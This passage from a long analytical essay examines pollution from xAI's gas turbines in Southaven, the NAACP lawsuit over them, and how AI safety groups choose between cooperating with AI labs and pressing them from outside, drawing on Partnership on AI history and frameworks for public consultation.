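Two research teams studied the site with a NASA satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide every daylight hour, and both found that levels near the turbines had risen by about half. Qiang and colleagues also used a second satellite to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations in the United States. No other location had shown such an unusual increase in any year since 2020. The increase grew as xAI added turbines, and it extended downwind of them. Two nearby power plants could not explain the increase, because they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did. Satellites measure the gas in a whole column of air, not what people inhale at street level, but this is still strong evidence that the turbines caused the rise.

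The turbines' emissions are much less certain. Estimates from WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, and others range widely, partly because xAI kept adding turbines. The table converts the estimates to metric tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP | 33 turbines, April 2026 | Maximum potential emissions | 2,300 |
| WPLN | 59 turbines, July 2026 | xAI's own emission data | 4,000 |
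| Qiang and colleagues | April to July 2026 | Turbine models and running times | 1,900 |
| Gauld and colleagues | March to mid-August 2026 | Satellite plumes | 7,600 |
| Permit for the permanent plant | 41 turbines with controls | Legal limit | about 400 |

Gauld and colleagues nearly doubled their raw satellite estimate because the same method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys. If the method underestimates Southaven's emissions by a smaller proportion, their figure is too high. Continuous monitors on the turbines would show whether it is, but Mississippi does not require them for temporary turbines. Even the lowest estimate is more than four times what the permanent plant may emit.

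About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, whose officials had no say in Mississippi's decision. Qiang and colleagues calculate that 76% are Black, 27% live below the poverty line and 30,000 are children. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor with recent data is 25 kilometres away.

They also estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year through the fine particles that nitrogen oxides form, or about 8.5 using a more recent study of how particles affect mortality. Those particles take hours to form, so only half of the deaths occur within 150 kilometres. The estimate leaves out ozone, childhood asthma and particles the turbines emit directly. If the higher satellite figure for emissions is right, there would be roughly four times as many deaths.

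Catalytic controls would prevent most of this damage, but they look like a bad investment when a turbine is labelled "temporary". Over 30 years, controls on a new turbine would prevent damage worth about one and a half times their cost, counting harm to people in every state. If the turbine stayed only a year or two, the damage prevented would be worth less than the controls cost. But the company that leases turbines to xAI expects them to last 25 years, so the same turbine can move from one "temporary" site to the next without ever meeting the standard for a permanent one.

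The plant also affects the climate. According to WPLN, the Southern Environmental Law Center, one of the groups suing xAI on behalf of the NAACP, calculated that 59 turbines would release the equivalent of 7 to 8 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. In Tennessee, only the largest coal plant releases more. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every turbine runs all the time and their capacity exceeded what Colossus 2 needed.

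### The lawsuits

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens take polluters to court. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). In May it asked the court to halt the unpermitted turbines while the case proceeds. One of its witnesses, a nurse named Khadijah Sheard, lived less than a mile from the plant and moved away because of it.

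xAI replied that the turbines were exempt, that it had relied on the regulator's letter and that citizen lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. In June the Justice Department asked the court to let the government join the case and end it. The Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security and revealed that the military had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to fire thousands of missiles in the war with Iran, as DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reported.

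Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the NAACP's pollution case against xAI but could not end it over the NAACP's objection (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) gives a full chronology). According to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026), the Justice Department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the case despite the objection.

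On 30 October Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources and that the regulator's letter did not bind the court. xAI has therefore lost its main defence at this stage, but the ruling does not decide whether the company broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* lists case updates up to 30 October, and none of them reports a decision on halting the turbines.

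Southaven residents have brought a separate class action over noise. They say the noise is nearly constant, disrupts their sleep and has lowered their home values, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims as legally flawed.

### Whether AI's growth fits the physical world

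Some critics think the problem goes far beyond any one neighbourhood. A June 2026 essay addressed to effective altruists asked what world AI is supposed to be safe for. It argued that safety researchers have inherited from economics the habit of explaining growth by capital and labour and treating energy and minerals as always available.

The essay describes three pressures that make each other worse. Cheap conventional oil peaked between 2005 and 2008. Miners must dig up more rock for each tonne of metal because ore grades are falling; in Chile's copper mines, the average grade fell by more than a quarter in a decade. Forests and soils, which have long absorbed much of humanity's carbon dioxide, took in far less than usual in 2023. AI adds to the demand. The essay cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres' electricity use is growing by 15% a year, and argues that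 more efficient chips will not solve this, because people use more computing when it gets cheaper.

The author argues that safety researchers assume institutions, power supplies and supply chains will keep working. The main evidence is the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety, which does not mention resource limits. The author wants researchers to study how AI risks would change in a world of shortages and failing institutions. The author also wants someone to add up the minerals and energy that AI and the switch to clean power will need together, which nobody has done.

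The proposal to study AI risk under shortages is good, and it belongs to safety research by any definition. A government short of power might cut the staff who oversee AI systems, or hand more decisions to those systems to save money. The other proposal is work for energy and mining economists, and the essay claims too much for it. Nobody can know that AI's growth exceeds what the planet can supply until someone calculates the combined demand. The oil, ore and carbon trends also began long before the AI boom, and the author does not estimate how much AI adds to them. The author does concede that some figures are contested and that one bad year for forests is not a trend.

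### Masley's case against the backlash

Andy Masley, an effective altruist who worries about advanced AI, has spent much of the past two years correcting environmental claims about it. He kept meeting people who refused to try a chatbot because a prompt uses as much energy as ten Google searches. He answered that ten searches also use almost no energy, and that skipping a prompt for the climate is like stopping a microwave a few seconds early. The arithmetic supports him, since a 1,100-watt microwave uses 0.3 watt-hours in one second.

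He then found similar mistakes in reporting on data centres. One famous headline led readers to think that a data centre had used so much water that its neighbours' taps ran dry, but the article was about the centre's construction, not the water it used in operation.

Masley thinks safety advocates should not repeat such claims to win allies, even if doing so might slow AI down. Advocates are already asking the public to believe something extraordinary, and people who catch them misleading the public about water will not trust them about extinction. He also thinks the claims encourage people to believe AI is a useless waste, which makes it harder to see that it could be powerful enough to be dangerous.

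Masley doubts that local opposition slows AI much. A company that one county rejects usually builds in another. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a state's one-year ban on new data centres would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked centres elsewhere. Labs train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knew of no successful campaign against any of them. Most restrictions would therefore make AI slower and more expensive for the public without affecting the training that worries him. Pushing computing into many small buildings could make dangerous training harder to find. He says he could be wrong if the backlash led to a national moratorium with strict export controls.

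He also fears that a politician who supports a moratorium will get credit for being tough on AI, and that voters will then see no need to regulate the models. This reverses the distraction charge, since data centres would be drawing attention away from catastrophe. It needs the same kind of evidence as the original charge, but Masley offers only his impression of political commentary. He does cite a related poll by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, in which very few opponents of data centres gave reasons resembling AI safety concerns.

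Masley is tentative about most of this, but he is confident that people are "blatantly, consistently mistaken" about local effects and would usually accept a data centre if they knew all the costs and benefits. Southaven is a clear counterexample. He mentions Colossus only as an exception to the rule that training sites are far from angry residents, and does not discuss its turbines. Nobody asked the residents to weigh costs and benefits before the turbines arrived, or offered them a community benefit agreement, a contract that commits a developer to local jobs, money or limits on pollution. Southaven was exceptional in the national satellite comparison, so it would be wrong to assume that every data centre pollutes like this. But more of them may do so if developers build even a small part of the 189 gigawatts they have planned and regulators keep treating turbines as temporary.

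### Which local harms hold up

The best-supported complaint about Memphis and Southaven is that xAI ran dozens of turbines without air permits, most of them without standard pollution controls, and that this raised pollution in mainly Black neighbourhoods. Critics can make this complaint without exaggerating the deaths. The main estimate is a few deaths a year, mostly outside the area. The noise complaint is plausible because many residents describe the same thing, but readings taken inside their homes would be better evidence.

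Both sides' claims about electricity bills are much weaker. Opponents say Colossus 1 strains the grid, while Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, says xAI's investment will keep rates from rising. Neither claim is convincing without the utility's accounts. Both sides may also overlook a trade-off. A data centre with its own turbines takes less power from the public grid, which can protect other customers' bills, but it puts more pollution into the local air. A campaign that forces a company to generate its own power could therefore make the neighbours worse off.

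The weakest claims are about individual users. Telling people to feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question is bad advice, and it draws attention away from the companies and regulators who decide which pollution controls go on a turbine's exhaust.

### Silence as deference or as specialisation

A safety group that has never commented on any company's energy use is probably specialising. Its staff may know how to test a model for dangerous abilities but nothing about air pollution. The group also has a better reason to leave this subject to others than it has with data work, because the NAACP had environmental lawyers with experience and atmospheric scientists had satellite data. Its silence may still do harm, but is not by itself evidence that the group defers to industry.

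A group's silence is more suspicious when it is selective. For example, a group might ask the government to speed up permits for data centres so that the United States stays ahead of China, but then say the pollution is outside its field. Or it might praise one lab's promises on clean energy and ignore the pollution from another's turbines. The best evidence of deference would be drafts and emails showing that staff dropped a statement after a lab complained.

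It also matters which lab the group is silent about. A group that depends on Anthropic risks little by criticising xAI, so its silence on Southaven is weak evidence that dependence keeps it quiet. The Future of Life Institute's record would be more informative, because the Musk Foundation was once one of its main donors. Advocates can also have the opposite incentive, if they want to use the backlash against the labs, but Masley says that nobody senior in AI safety or effective altruism has ever asked him to keep quiet about bad statistics in order to slow AI.

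One part of the Southaven case matters to any group that wants binding rules for labs. xAI installed its equipment first and relied on a two-paragraph letter from a regulator. When citizens went to court, the government tried to end their case by arguing that the military needed the company's AI. A lab could use the same argument against a law that lets a regulator block a dangerous model. A group that campaigns for such a law has a reason to follow this case, and perhaps to file a brief in it, even if it takes no position on nitrogen dioxide pollution.

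## Deciding whether to work with a lab, press it from outside, or do both

AI safety groups can work with a lab's staff, press the lab from outside, or do both. Many have relationships with labs that they could lose by suing or campaigning, so they have to decide beforehand how much those relationships matter. The NAACP had no such relationship with xAI when it sued over the Southaven turbines.

### The case for each strategy

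Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, assumes that AI companies will spend little on safety and looks for cheap measures they could adopt anyway. Finding these measures takes detailed knowledge of how the companies work, much of which only their staff have. In *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, he argues that talking to staff also improves his own thinking, because they know enough to catch a bad argument. Campaigners have to persuade officials and members of the public who give the subject little time, and Shlegeris often finds the campaigners "disconnected from reality and sloppy with their thinking". He grants that moderates can become too friendly with companies, and that thinking clearly about details does not make their strategy right.

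Several readers objected. One thought friendliness was a bigger problem than Shlegeris allowed, because the better you know people, the harder it is to see their work as harmful. A PauseAI volunteer denied that campaigners ignore details. The volunteer said a recent PauseAI campaign concerned specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had allegedly broken, and that the organisers had considered how DeepMind staff would feel. But the volunteer admitted struggling to get lab employees into a real conversation.

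Insiders have also had results in government. Transformer credits them with the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order, testing requirements in the EU's AI Act, and the British AI Security Institute's success in hiring from the labs. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU began weakening and delaying its act.

Campaigners think such gains are fragile because no group of voters defends them. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI but said she could not act without public support. PauseAI has an organised presence in more than 15 countries and has spent about $600,000 since 2023, which is little by the standards of the field.

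*The current bottleneck is political will* adds that companies already know most of the best safety practices but skip them because of competition, so someone has to enforce them. It cites tentative estimates by the researcher Greenblatt, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in a world like today's, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. With a strong international agreement and a slowdown, he puts it at about 7%. By those estimates, a campaign that raised the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point would cut the risk by nearly 0.4 points. Greenblatt's figures are guesses, and they estimate the benefit of political will without showing that protest creates it.

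The argument for doing both is that staff may know exactly what should change but be unable to get their managers to make the sacrifices it requires, while campaigners can put pressure on a lab but may ask for the wrong thing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI about how fast it can safely go, and quotes an insider who thinks Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. People who hold that view already agree with much of what the protesters say, but they need a law or a public outcry to make slowing down possible.

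### The dispute over burning bridges

Effective altruists argued about this in September 2023, after Remmelt Ellen proposed that AI safety funders pay for lawsuits by artists and writers whose work companies had used to train AI. Creators had filed six class actions in the United States. Ellen thought the law was more favourable in the EU, where nobody had sued yet. He wanted to enforce existing laws because he thought new ones would take years and lobbyists would weaken them, whereas a company being sued could only defend itself. If the first suits worked, he suggested, others could use employment law on behalf of data workers, or environmental law against polluting data centres. His model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that had sued one coal plant after another.

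One commenter accepted protests and calls for a moratorium but opposed "nuisance lawsuits" against the labs. The commenter thought the suits would turn sympathetic insiders against the movement and convince them that it was acting in bad faith, and that a minor annoyance to the labs would not justify losing those people.

Ellen answered that good relations had helped the labs grow. He said effective altruists often reject any campaign that would really restrict a company, for fear that its leaders will stop working with them. In his view, this gives the company the power. He contrasted this approach with that of farm animal groups, which publicise a company's failings, draft binding commitments for it to sign and increase the pressure until it signs.

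Ellen is right that access gives a group no leverage if the group is too afraid of losing it. But how much a group should fear losing access depends on what the access has achieved. If nobody can name a decision the lab made differently because of the relationship, the group would lose little if the access ended. If an evaluator with access finds dangerous faults in unreleased models, both the evaluator and the public would lose much more.

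Nobody in the debate offered evidence that lawsuits turn insiders away. The best-known case of pressure on an AI project suggests that staff may join in when they share the complaint. Google employees staged walkouts over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI with drones, and Google withdrew, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*. A suit that staff consider frivolous might well turn them away, as the commenter feared.

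Others questioned whether the lawsuits would reduce the risk of extinction even if they succeeded. One critic observed that an AI running on geothermal power is no less dangerous than one running on coal, and that laws that take effect only after harm are better suited to gradual problems than to a model suddenly becoming dangerous inside a lab. Losing a suit can also set a harmful precedent. Ellen accepted this last point and said it was why he wanted to prepare the European case carefully. An early American suit over an image generator had contained technical mistakes.

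Another commenter defended him with an analogy. Suppose an environmental group wants to stop a coal plant because of its carbon emissions. The neighbours are already suing because the plant will spoil their view and lacks proper planning permission. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the neighbours but not the environmentalists. The commenter thought the group would still be "insane not to support the locals", because they are doing most of the work, delay is expensive, and the company may never find another site.

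The analogy holds when the neighbours' remedy is to stop the project, but not when the company can satisfy them and carry on. A third commenter pointed out that creators might settle for royalties, which would leave the labs free to build whatever they liked. Ellen replied that the artists he knew wanted to be asked for consent, not just paid. This disagreement is a good reason to check what an ally would accept before paying for its lawyers. In Southaven, for example, xAI could fit pollution controls to every turbine and train its models as before. The neighbours' lawsuit is worth supporting for their sake, but it is unlikely to slow AI down.

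The analogy has since become more relevant. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) counts more than 800 American community groups organising against data centres, and says that opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. It concludes that allies can be useful even when their reasons differ. But Masley doubts that such delays slow AI much.

The two sides also disagreed about which approach would be faster. A supporter of a global pause said lawsuits were far too slow and offered to contribute if any could finish within 6 to 12 months. Ellen thought a pause would take even longer, because negotiating a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took from 1946 to 1968. Three years later, neither lawsuits nor the campaign for a pause has stopped a lab from training a larger model.

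The commenter who had warned about nuisance lawsuits eventually agreed with part of Ellen's case, saying that the movement had relied too much on the inside game and now needed outside pressure as well. The commenter thought the earlier approach had made sense while the movement was small and the public seemed impossible to persuade. Ellen welcomed this and asked how much effort should go to each approach, but the discussion did not settle the question.

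### A bargaining example

Whether working with a lab and pressing it from outside help each other depends partly on what the lab expects to happen after it makes a concession. In an invented example, a concession would cost a lab $10 million. If the lab refuses, a campaign has a 20% chance of causing a delay costing $100 million.

| | Lab refuses | Lab concedes and the campaign ends | Lab concedes but other groups carry on |
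|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the concession | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of the delay | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Expected cost of the delay | $20 million | $0 | $15 million |
| Total expected cost | $20 million | $10 million | $25 million |

The lab saves $10 million by conceding if that ends the campaign. If other groups continue the campaign and the chance of delay is still 15%, conceding costs the lab $5 million more than refusing. A concession saves money when it costs less than the cost of the delay multiplied by the reduction in the chance of delay. In this example, the chance has to fall by more than ten percentage points, to below 10%.

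An insider who tells managers that a concession will end the protests is making a promise for protesters the insider does not control. If the protests continue, the managers will have less reason to listen next time. The insider would do better to defend the measure on its merits or ask for something cheaper. The lab gains from any concession that costs less than $5 million, even if conceding lowers the chance of delay only from 20% to 15%.

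Outsiders should say in advance what would end their campaign, and try to get the other groups to accept the same terms. If they can't, they can still make refusal more expensive. If refusing would anger more people and raise the chance of a delay to 30%, the expected cost of refusing would be $30 million, and conceding would save the lab $5 million even if a 15% chance of delay remained. The lab still has a reason to concede when some protest will continue, as long as conceding leaves it clearly better off than refusing. It loses that reason if it will face the same pressure whatever it does.

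In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Tyler Johnston, a former farm animal campaigner, warns that executives will stop admitting danger if activists use those admissions against them, and that labs will stop publishing safety policies if a weak policy attracts more anger than having none. He gives the example of campaigners who did not demand more when the restaurant chain Popeyes made progress, although he thinks its supply chain probably still involves animal abuse. Demanding more would have shown the company that it would suffer even if it improved.

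The risk of this approach is that a company can be praised for a step that changes little. A group can reduce this risk if, when it credits the step, it also publishes what is still missing and a date for the next review.

Real campaigns are more complicated than the example. *Corporate campaigns determining the scale of the ask* argues similarly that a company should pay up to the expected damage to avoid a campaign, but warns that precise estimates are unreliable. Some demands may also cost a company more than any campaign could. A pause that cut Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion by 1% would cost its owners $3.8 billion. But labs are racing, so even a short delay may frighten them more than it would a restaurant chain.

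### What other movements found

AI safety advocates cite the campaigns for farm animals most warmly as a precedent. In 2023, Jamie Harris argued in *Corporate campaigns work* that negotiation backed by pressure had brought sweeping reforms at food companies, and that AI safety had no one doing the same. Harris placed GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, at one end of the field and PauseAI at the other, with question marks between them. He suggested that longtermist donors pay to borrow experienced campaigners from the animal movement.

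Donors who fund AI safety and prefer to influence AI labs quietly also helped pay for those confrontational campaigns. A contributor to *Cage free in the US*, a discussion of efforts to get hens out of cages, says that the campaign group The Humane League devised most of the strategy. The contributor believes nobody would replace Open Philanthropy's funding if it disappeared.

These accounts come from people close to the campaigns, and the lesson may not apply well to AI labs. A restaurant chain can buy different eggs and still sell breakfast, but a lab that stops training larger models gives up its main product. One sceptic also noticed that the animal campaigns seem to have worked only on companies that sell to the public. AI systems that write code are sold mainly to businesses, whose managers may not care about a protest.

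Environmental groups face the same choice between partnering with companies and confronting them, and it is hard to tell which works better. Companies that were already willing to change are more likely to accept a partner, so the partnership may not be what caused their later improvement. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2024) write that people tend to see campaign groups either as principled or as vulnerable to capture by companies. They study the timing of campaigns, one of the few things outsiders can observe about these groups. They start from the idea that groups time campaigns strategically, and find that media coverage amplifies a campaign. A safety group could apply that finding by waiting to criticize a lab until the lab releases a model or a legislature votes.

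There is better evidence on the radical flank effect, the effect that militant groups have on moderate ones. In two online experiments, Simpson and colleagues (2022) described animal rights and climate movements to 2,772 people. When one faction used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, people supported the same moderate faction more because it seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect.

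A British survey of 1,415 people found something similar outside the laboratory. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil, a group known for disruptive protests, also came to support and identify with Friends of the Earth more. Both results were statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.007). But something else could have caused both the awareness and the support, so the survey is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments.

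Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the effect can also be negative, particularly after violence. She cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits the group with raising the issue's profile, after which moderate groups won policy changes.

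AI safety already has a radical flank. In Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI says the founders of Stop AI formed their own group because PauseAI would not let them take illegal direct action. Police arrested three Stop AI protesters in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Later that year OpenAI locked down the offices because of a threat allegedly made by someone linked to Stop AI. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence. The writer Anton Leicht fears that people will associate serious safety organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

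The experiments suggest that Leicht's fear is exaggerated where people can tell the groups apart. They measured only public opinion, so they do not show that labs or legislators make more concessions. They also do not justify funding illegal protest in the hope of looking reasonable. A moderate group can benefit from a radical flank without encouraging it, and should keep its membership and money visibly separate from the radicals'.

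### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is the longest-running test of whether civil society can change AI companies by working with them. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in September 2016 to develop good practices for AI, and Apple joined as a founding member the following January. The companies funded it with multi-year grants. Under the rules in its *Transparency and Governance*, companies and nonprofits hold equal numbers of board seats, corporate donors cannot earmark their main contributions, and the board does not decide what individual projects conclude. The board does approve the overall research plan and every new member.

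Civil society groups joined the Partnership on AI because they wanted to reach engineers while the technology was young. Carol Rose, who ran the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, hoped to put human rights on the scientists' agenda. She said she would leave if the partnership proved toothless, according to Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017). OpenAI, then a new nonprofit, sent Dario Amodei. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* listed Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the early partners, but raised doubts about recommendations that might conflict with the corporate members' business.

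Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI in about 2019. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. It resigned in October 2020. Its letter complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said Access Now had not found that the partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technology for mass surveillance, and had concluded that the partnership would never support one.

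Terah Lyons, then the partnership's director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that the partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She cited early results, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also said that work on fairness had influenced how companies handled the problem, but she would not name them.

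The Partnership on AI's handling of facial recognition shows the limits of a body that needs its members to agree. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology, and the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned against it. The partnership published educational material and took no position. In June 2020, during mass protests, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling the technology to the police. The timing suggests that public pressure brought about this change within weeks, after membership had failed to, although the companies may have had other reasons. The ACLU also showed that a group can campaign against other members' products while remaining a member.

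WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, stayed in the partnership and says it gained influence over the partnership's guidelines for AI-generated video, images and sound. *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) describes how WITNESS helped with the guidelines from the start and raised dangers that people had identified at its workshops in Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and elsewhere. WITNESS also stresses that the guidelines cannot replace law.

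Eighteen supporters later submitted case studies of how they applied the guidelines. TikTok's case study describes new labels for AI-made content. Companies write their own case studies, so these are weak evidence that a company did anything it had not already planned. Stronger evidence would be an internal record of a company changing a product decision after a nonprofit member objected.

The partnership is now larger and has more varied funding. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), companies provided 53% of its revenue and foundations 47%. In May, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a further $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders. The partnership's current list of partners includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Sama, whose Nairobi staff labelled text for ChatGPT. It also includes the ACLU, WITNESS and the AI Now Institute, one of the industry's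 sharpest critics. Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are not on the list, though the latter appeared on an earlier one.

Partnership on AI has taken up new subjects as the technology has changed. In October 2026 it announced a programme on AI and psychological well-being, with eight new partners in that field (Partnership on AI, 2026). One of its directors had argued in March for collaboration on chatbots and mental health (Leibowicz and Saltz, 2026, *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*). The subject is promising for a consensus body because companies and health charities both want to prevent suicides. They will find it harder to agree on whether a company should make a chatbot less engaging if it would lose users as a result.

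### Conditions that favour each choice

Working with a lab makes most sense when the change a group wants is easy for the lab to make and depends on technical detail that outsiders cannot see, such as monitoring a model's behaviour during testing. The group also needs to be free to publish what it learns and able to survive if the relationship ends. A group that can do neither can expect the lab to get more from the arrangement than it does.

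Outside pressure suits demands that would make a lab give up a lead over its rivals, because friendly staff can rarely grant these and a company that agrees today may change its mind next year. The aim should usually be a law that binds all the labs. Outside pressure also suits groups with little access to lose, and moments when the public is already angry. Waging Nonviolence argues that movements need a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a good story, money and a political opening. Campaigners who lack most of these may do better to prepare than to hold a small protest that gets no news coverage.

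Working with a lab and pressing it from outside combine best when separate organisations do each job. An evaluator can report faults to a lab while a campaign group, with its own donors, demands that the lab fix them. They do not need to coordinate closely, but the campaigners should know which measures are worth demanding, and the evaluator should refuse any agreement that requires it to criticise the campaign. One organisation can do both jobs if it is big enough to manage without the lab's goodwill, as the ACLU was.

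Before joining anything, a group should write down what would make it leave. Rose had the right idea in 2017, but "toothless" is hard to measure. A better test would name a decision, such as a limit on selling a particular product, and a deadline for the companies to make it.

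## Telling consultation that can change a decision from consultation that cannot

A group that knows which decision it wants to influence still has to work out whether a lab's invitation gives it any chance to do so. The best-known tool for judging a consultation comes from town planning, where this problem arose decades earlier.

### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programme for poor city neighbourhoods, ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or cure them of their objections. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people hear about a plan, comment on it or get a few committee seats, but officials still decide. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism. Citizens share the decision or make it themselves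 only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

The ladder ranks arrangements by how much power they give participants, regardless of how pleasant they are. Feelgood engagement usually belongs on the consultation rung, while a bad-tempered negotiation that ends in a joint decision is a partnership. The placation rung is a useful warning about advisory boards, because a community member with one vote in ten can be outvoted every time.

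*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) used the ladder to sort the methods that people in the AI industry had mentioned to them. It put surveys and requests for comment at the bottom, workshops and user testing in the middle, and cooperatives, audits and citizens' juries at the top. In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear evidence and reach a verdict. But the type of method is a poor guide to how much power people get, because a jury has none if the company can ignore its verdict, and a survey has a lot if the company has promised to follow the result.

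Giving the public more power over a decision is not always better. Residents should have a strong say over a power plant beside their homes, but few people would want a public vote on which details of a biological weapon a chatbot may reveal.

### What people inside the companies said

Groves and her colleagues worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed nine people at companies developing AI, from start-ups to very large firms, and three outside experts. Most approved of public participation, but few could describe any they had carried out. They most often mentioned asking outsiders, generally specialists, for feedback.

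The interviewees described several obstacles to participation. It took time and money, and few staff were trained for it. Nobody in particular was responsible for it, so the people who pushed for it got little credit. One interviewee wanted to do more but thought that other work, such as making language models truthful, would come first. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, because it might help competitors or make them look bad.

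General-purpose models made consultation harder. People can say what they think of a specific product, but it is difficult to ask them about a system with thousands of possible uses. One interviewee brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not find it useful.

Many of the interviewees worried about exploiting the people they consulted, and two used the term "participation washing". One interviewee at a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described the attitude they feared: "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

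The study is small, and most of its harshest quotations come from that one interviewee, so it can't show how often companies reject unwelcome answers. It is better evidence that participation was rare, because Groves and her colleagues recruited people who were already interested in the subject or belonged to their own networks, and even they had seen little of it. The interviews also suggest that the person who invites outsiders may care a great deal about their views but have no influence over the product, so outsiders should find out who will make the decision and ask to meet them.

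### A framework and two trials

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) has tried to turn such lessons into a procedure. Its *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* describes a framework that ECNL developed between 2022 and 2025 with the organisation SocietyInside and more than 300 people and groups from civil society, industry and government. The framework sets three conditions. The purpose must reflect the needs of the affected communities and the wider public as well as the developer's. The process must be fair and inclusive, and begin early enough for people to influence decisions. Participants' contributions must clearly shape the outcome, and the developer must tell participants what it did with them.

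ECNL tried the framework with the social media platform Discord, which was developing algorithmic tools to keep teenagers safe online, and with the city of Amsterdam, which was developing "scan bikes" that use AI to recognise images of public spaces. ECNL reports that residents' comments led to "concrete system changes" in Amsterdam and that people became more confident that the city would act on feedback. It reports no comparable change to Discord's tools.

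ECNL concludes that both trials confirmed the value of involving people early. This is sensible but goes beyond the evidence, because neither trial had a comparison in which people joined late, and ECNL was judging its own framework. The clearer success also came from a city government, whose leaders face residents at elections. The managers of Discord and of AI labs do not face election by the people they consult.

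### Rights-holders and community benefit agreements

The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, objects to the word "stakeholder", which companies use for anyone with an interest in a project. Its *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) proposes "rights-holders" for people whose lives an AI system materially affects, often without their knowledge or consent. The term covers data workers and people living near data centres as well as users. A company can choose which stakeholders to invite as a courtesy, but rights-holders have a claim on the company whether or not it invites them. Companies are already expected, under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, to find out whom their activities harm and to act on it.

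IHRB argues that people near data centres are often consulted but not heard, because companies collect information from them without sharing power. Companies can also withhold information that residents need to comment well on a site, such as how much water it uses. Technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that hide the energy and water use of individual data centres from residents, researchers and journalists.

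IHRB recommends community benefit agreements as one remedy, because they are binding contracts. If a developer breaks one, the community groups that signed it can go to court, which they could not do over a promise made at a public meeting.

IHRB concedes that these agreements work only where communities have bargaining power, which a developer can easily avoid giving them. Residents can bargain over a permit by threatening to oppose it, but in Southaven xAI installed its temporary turbines without one, so residents had no hearing at which to object. Agreements also need careful drafting, because a limit in tonnes, with a public monitor and a daily penalty, would be much easier to enforce than a promise of "reasonable efforts to reduce emissions".

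### Seven questions to ask

The ladder is about power, the interviews are about what goes wrong inside a company, ECNL's framework is about timing and feedback, and the human rights argument is about enforcement. Together they suggest seven questions a group can ask a lab before accepting an invitation.

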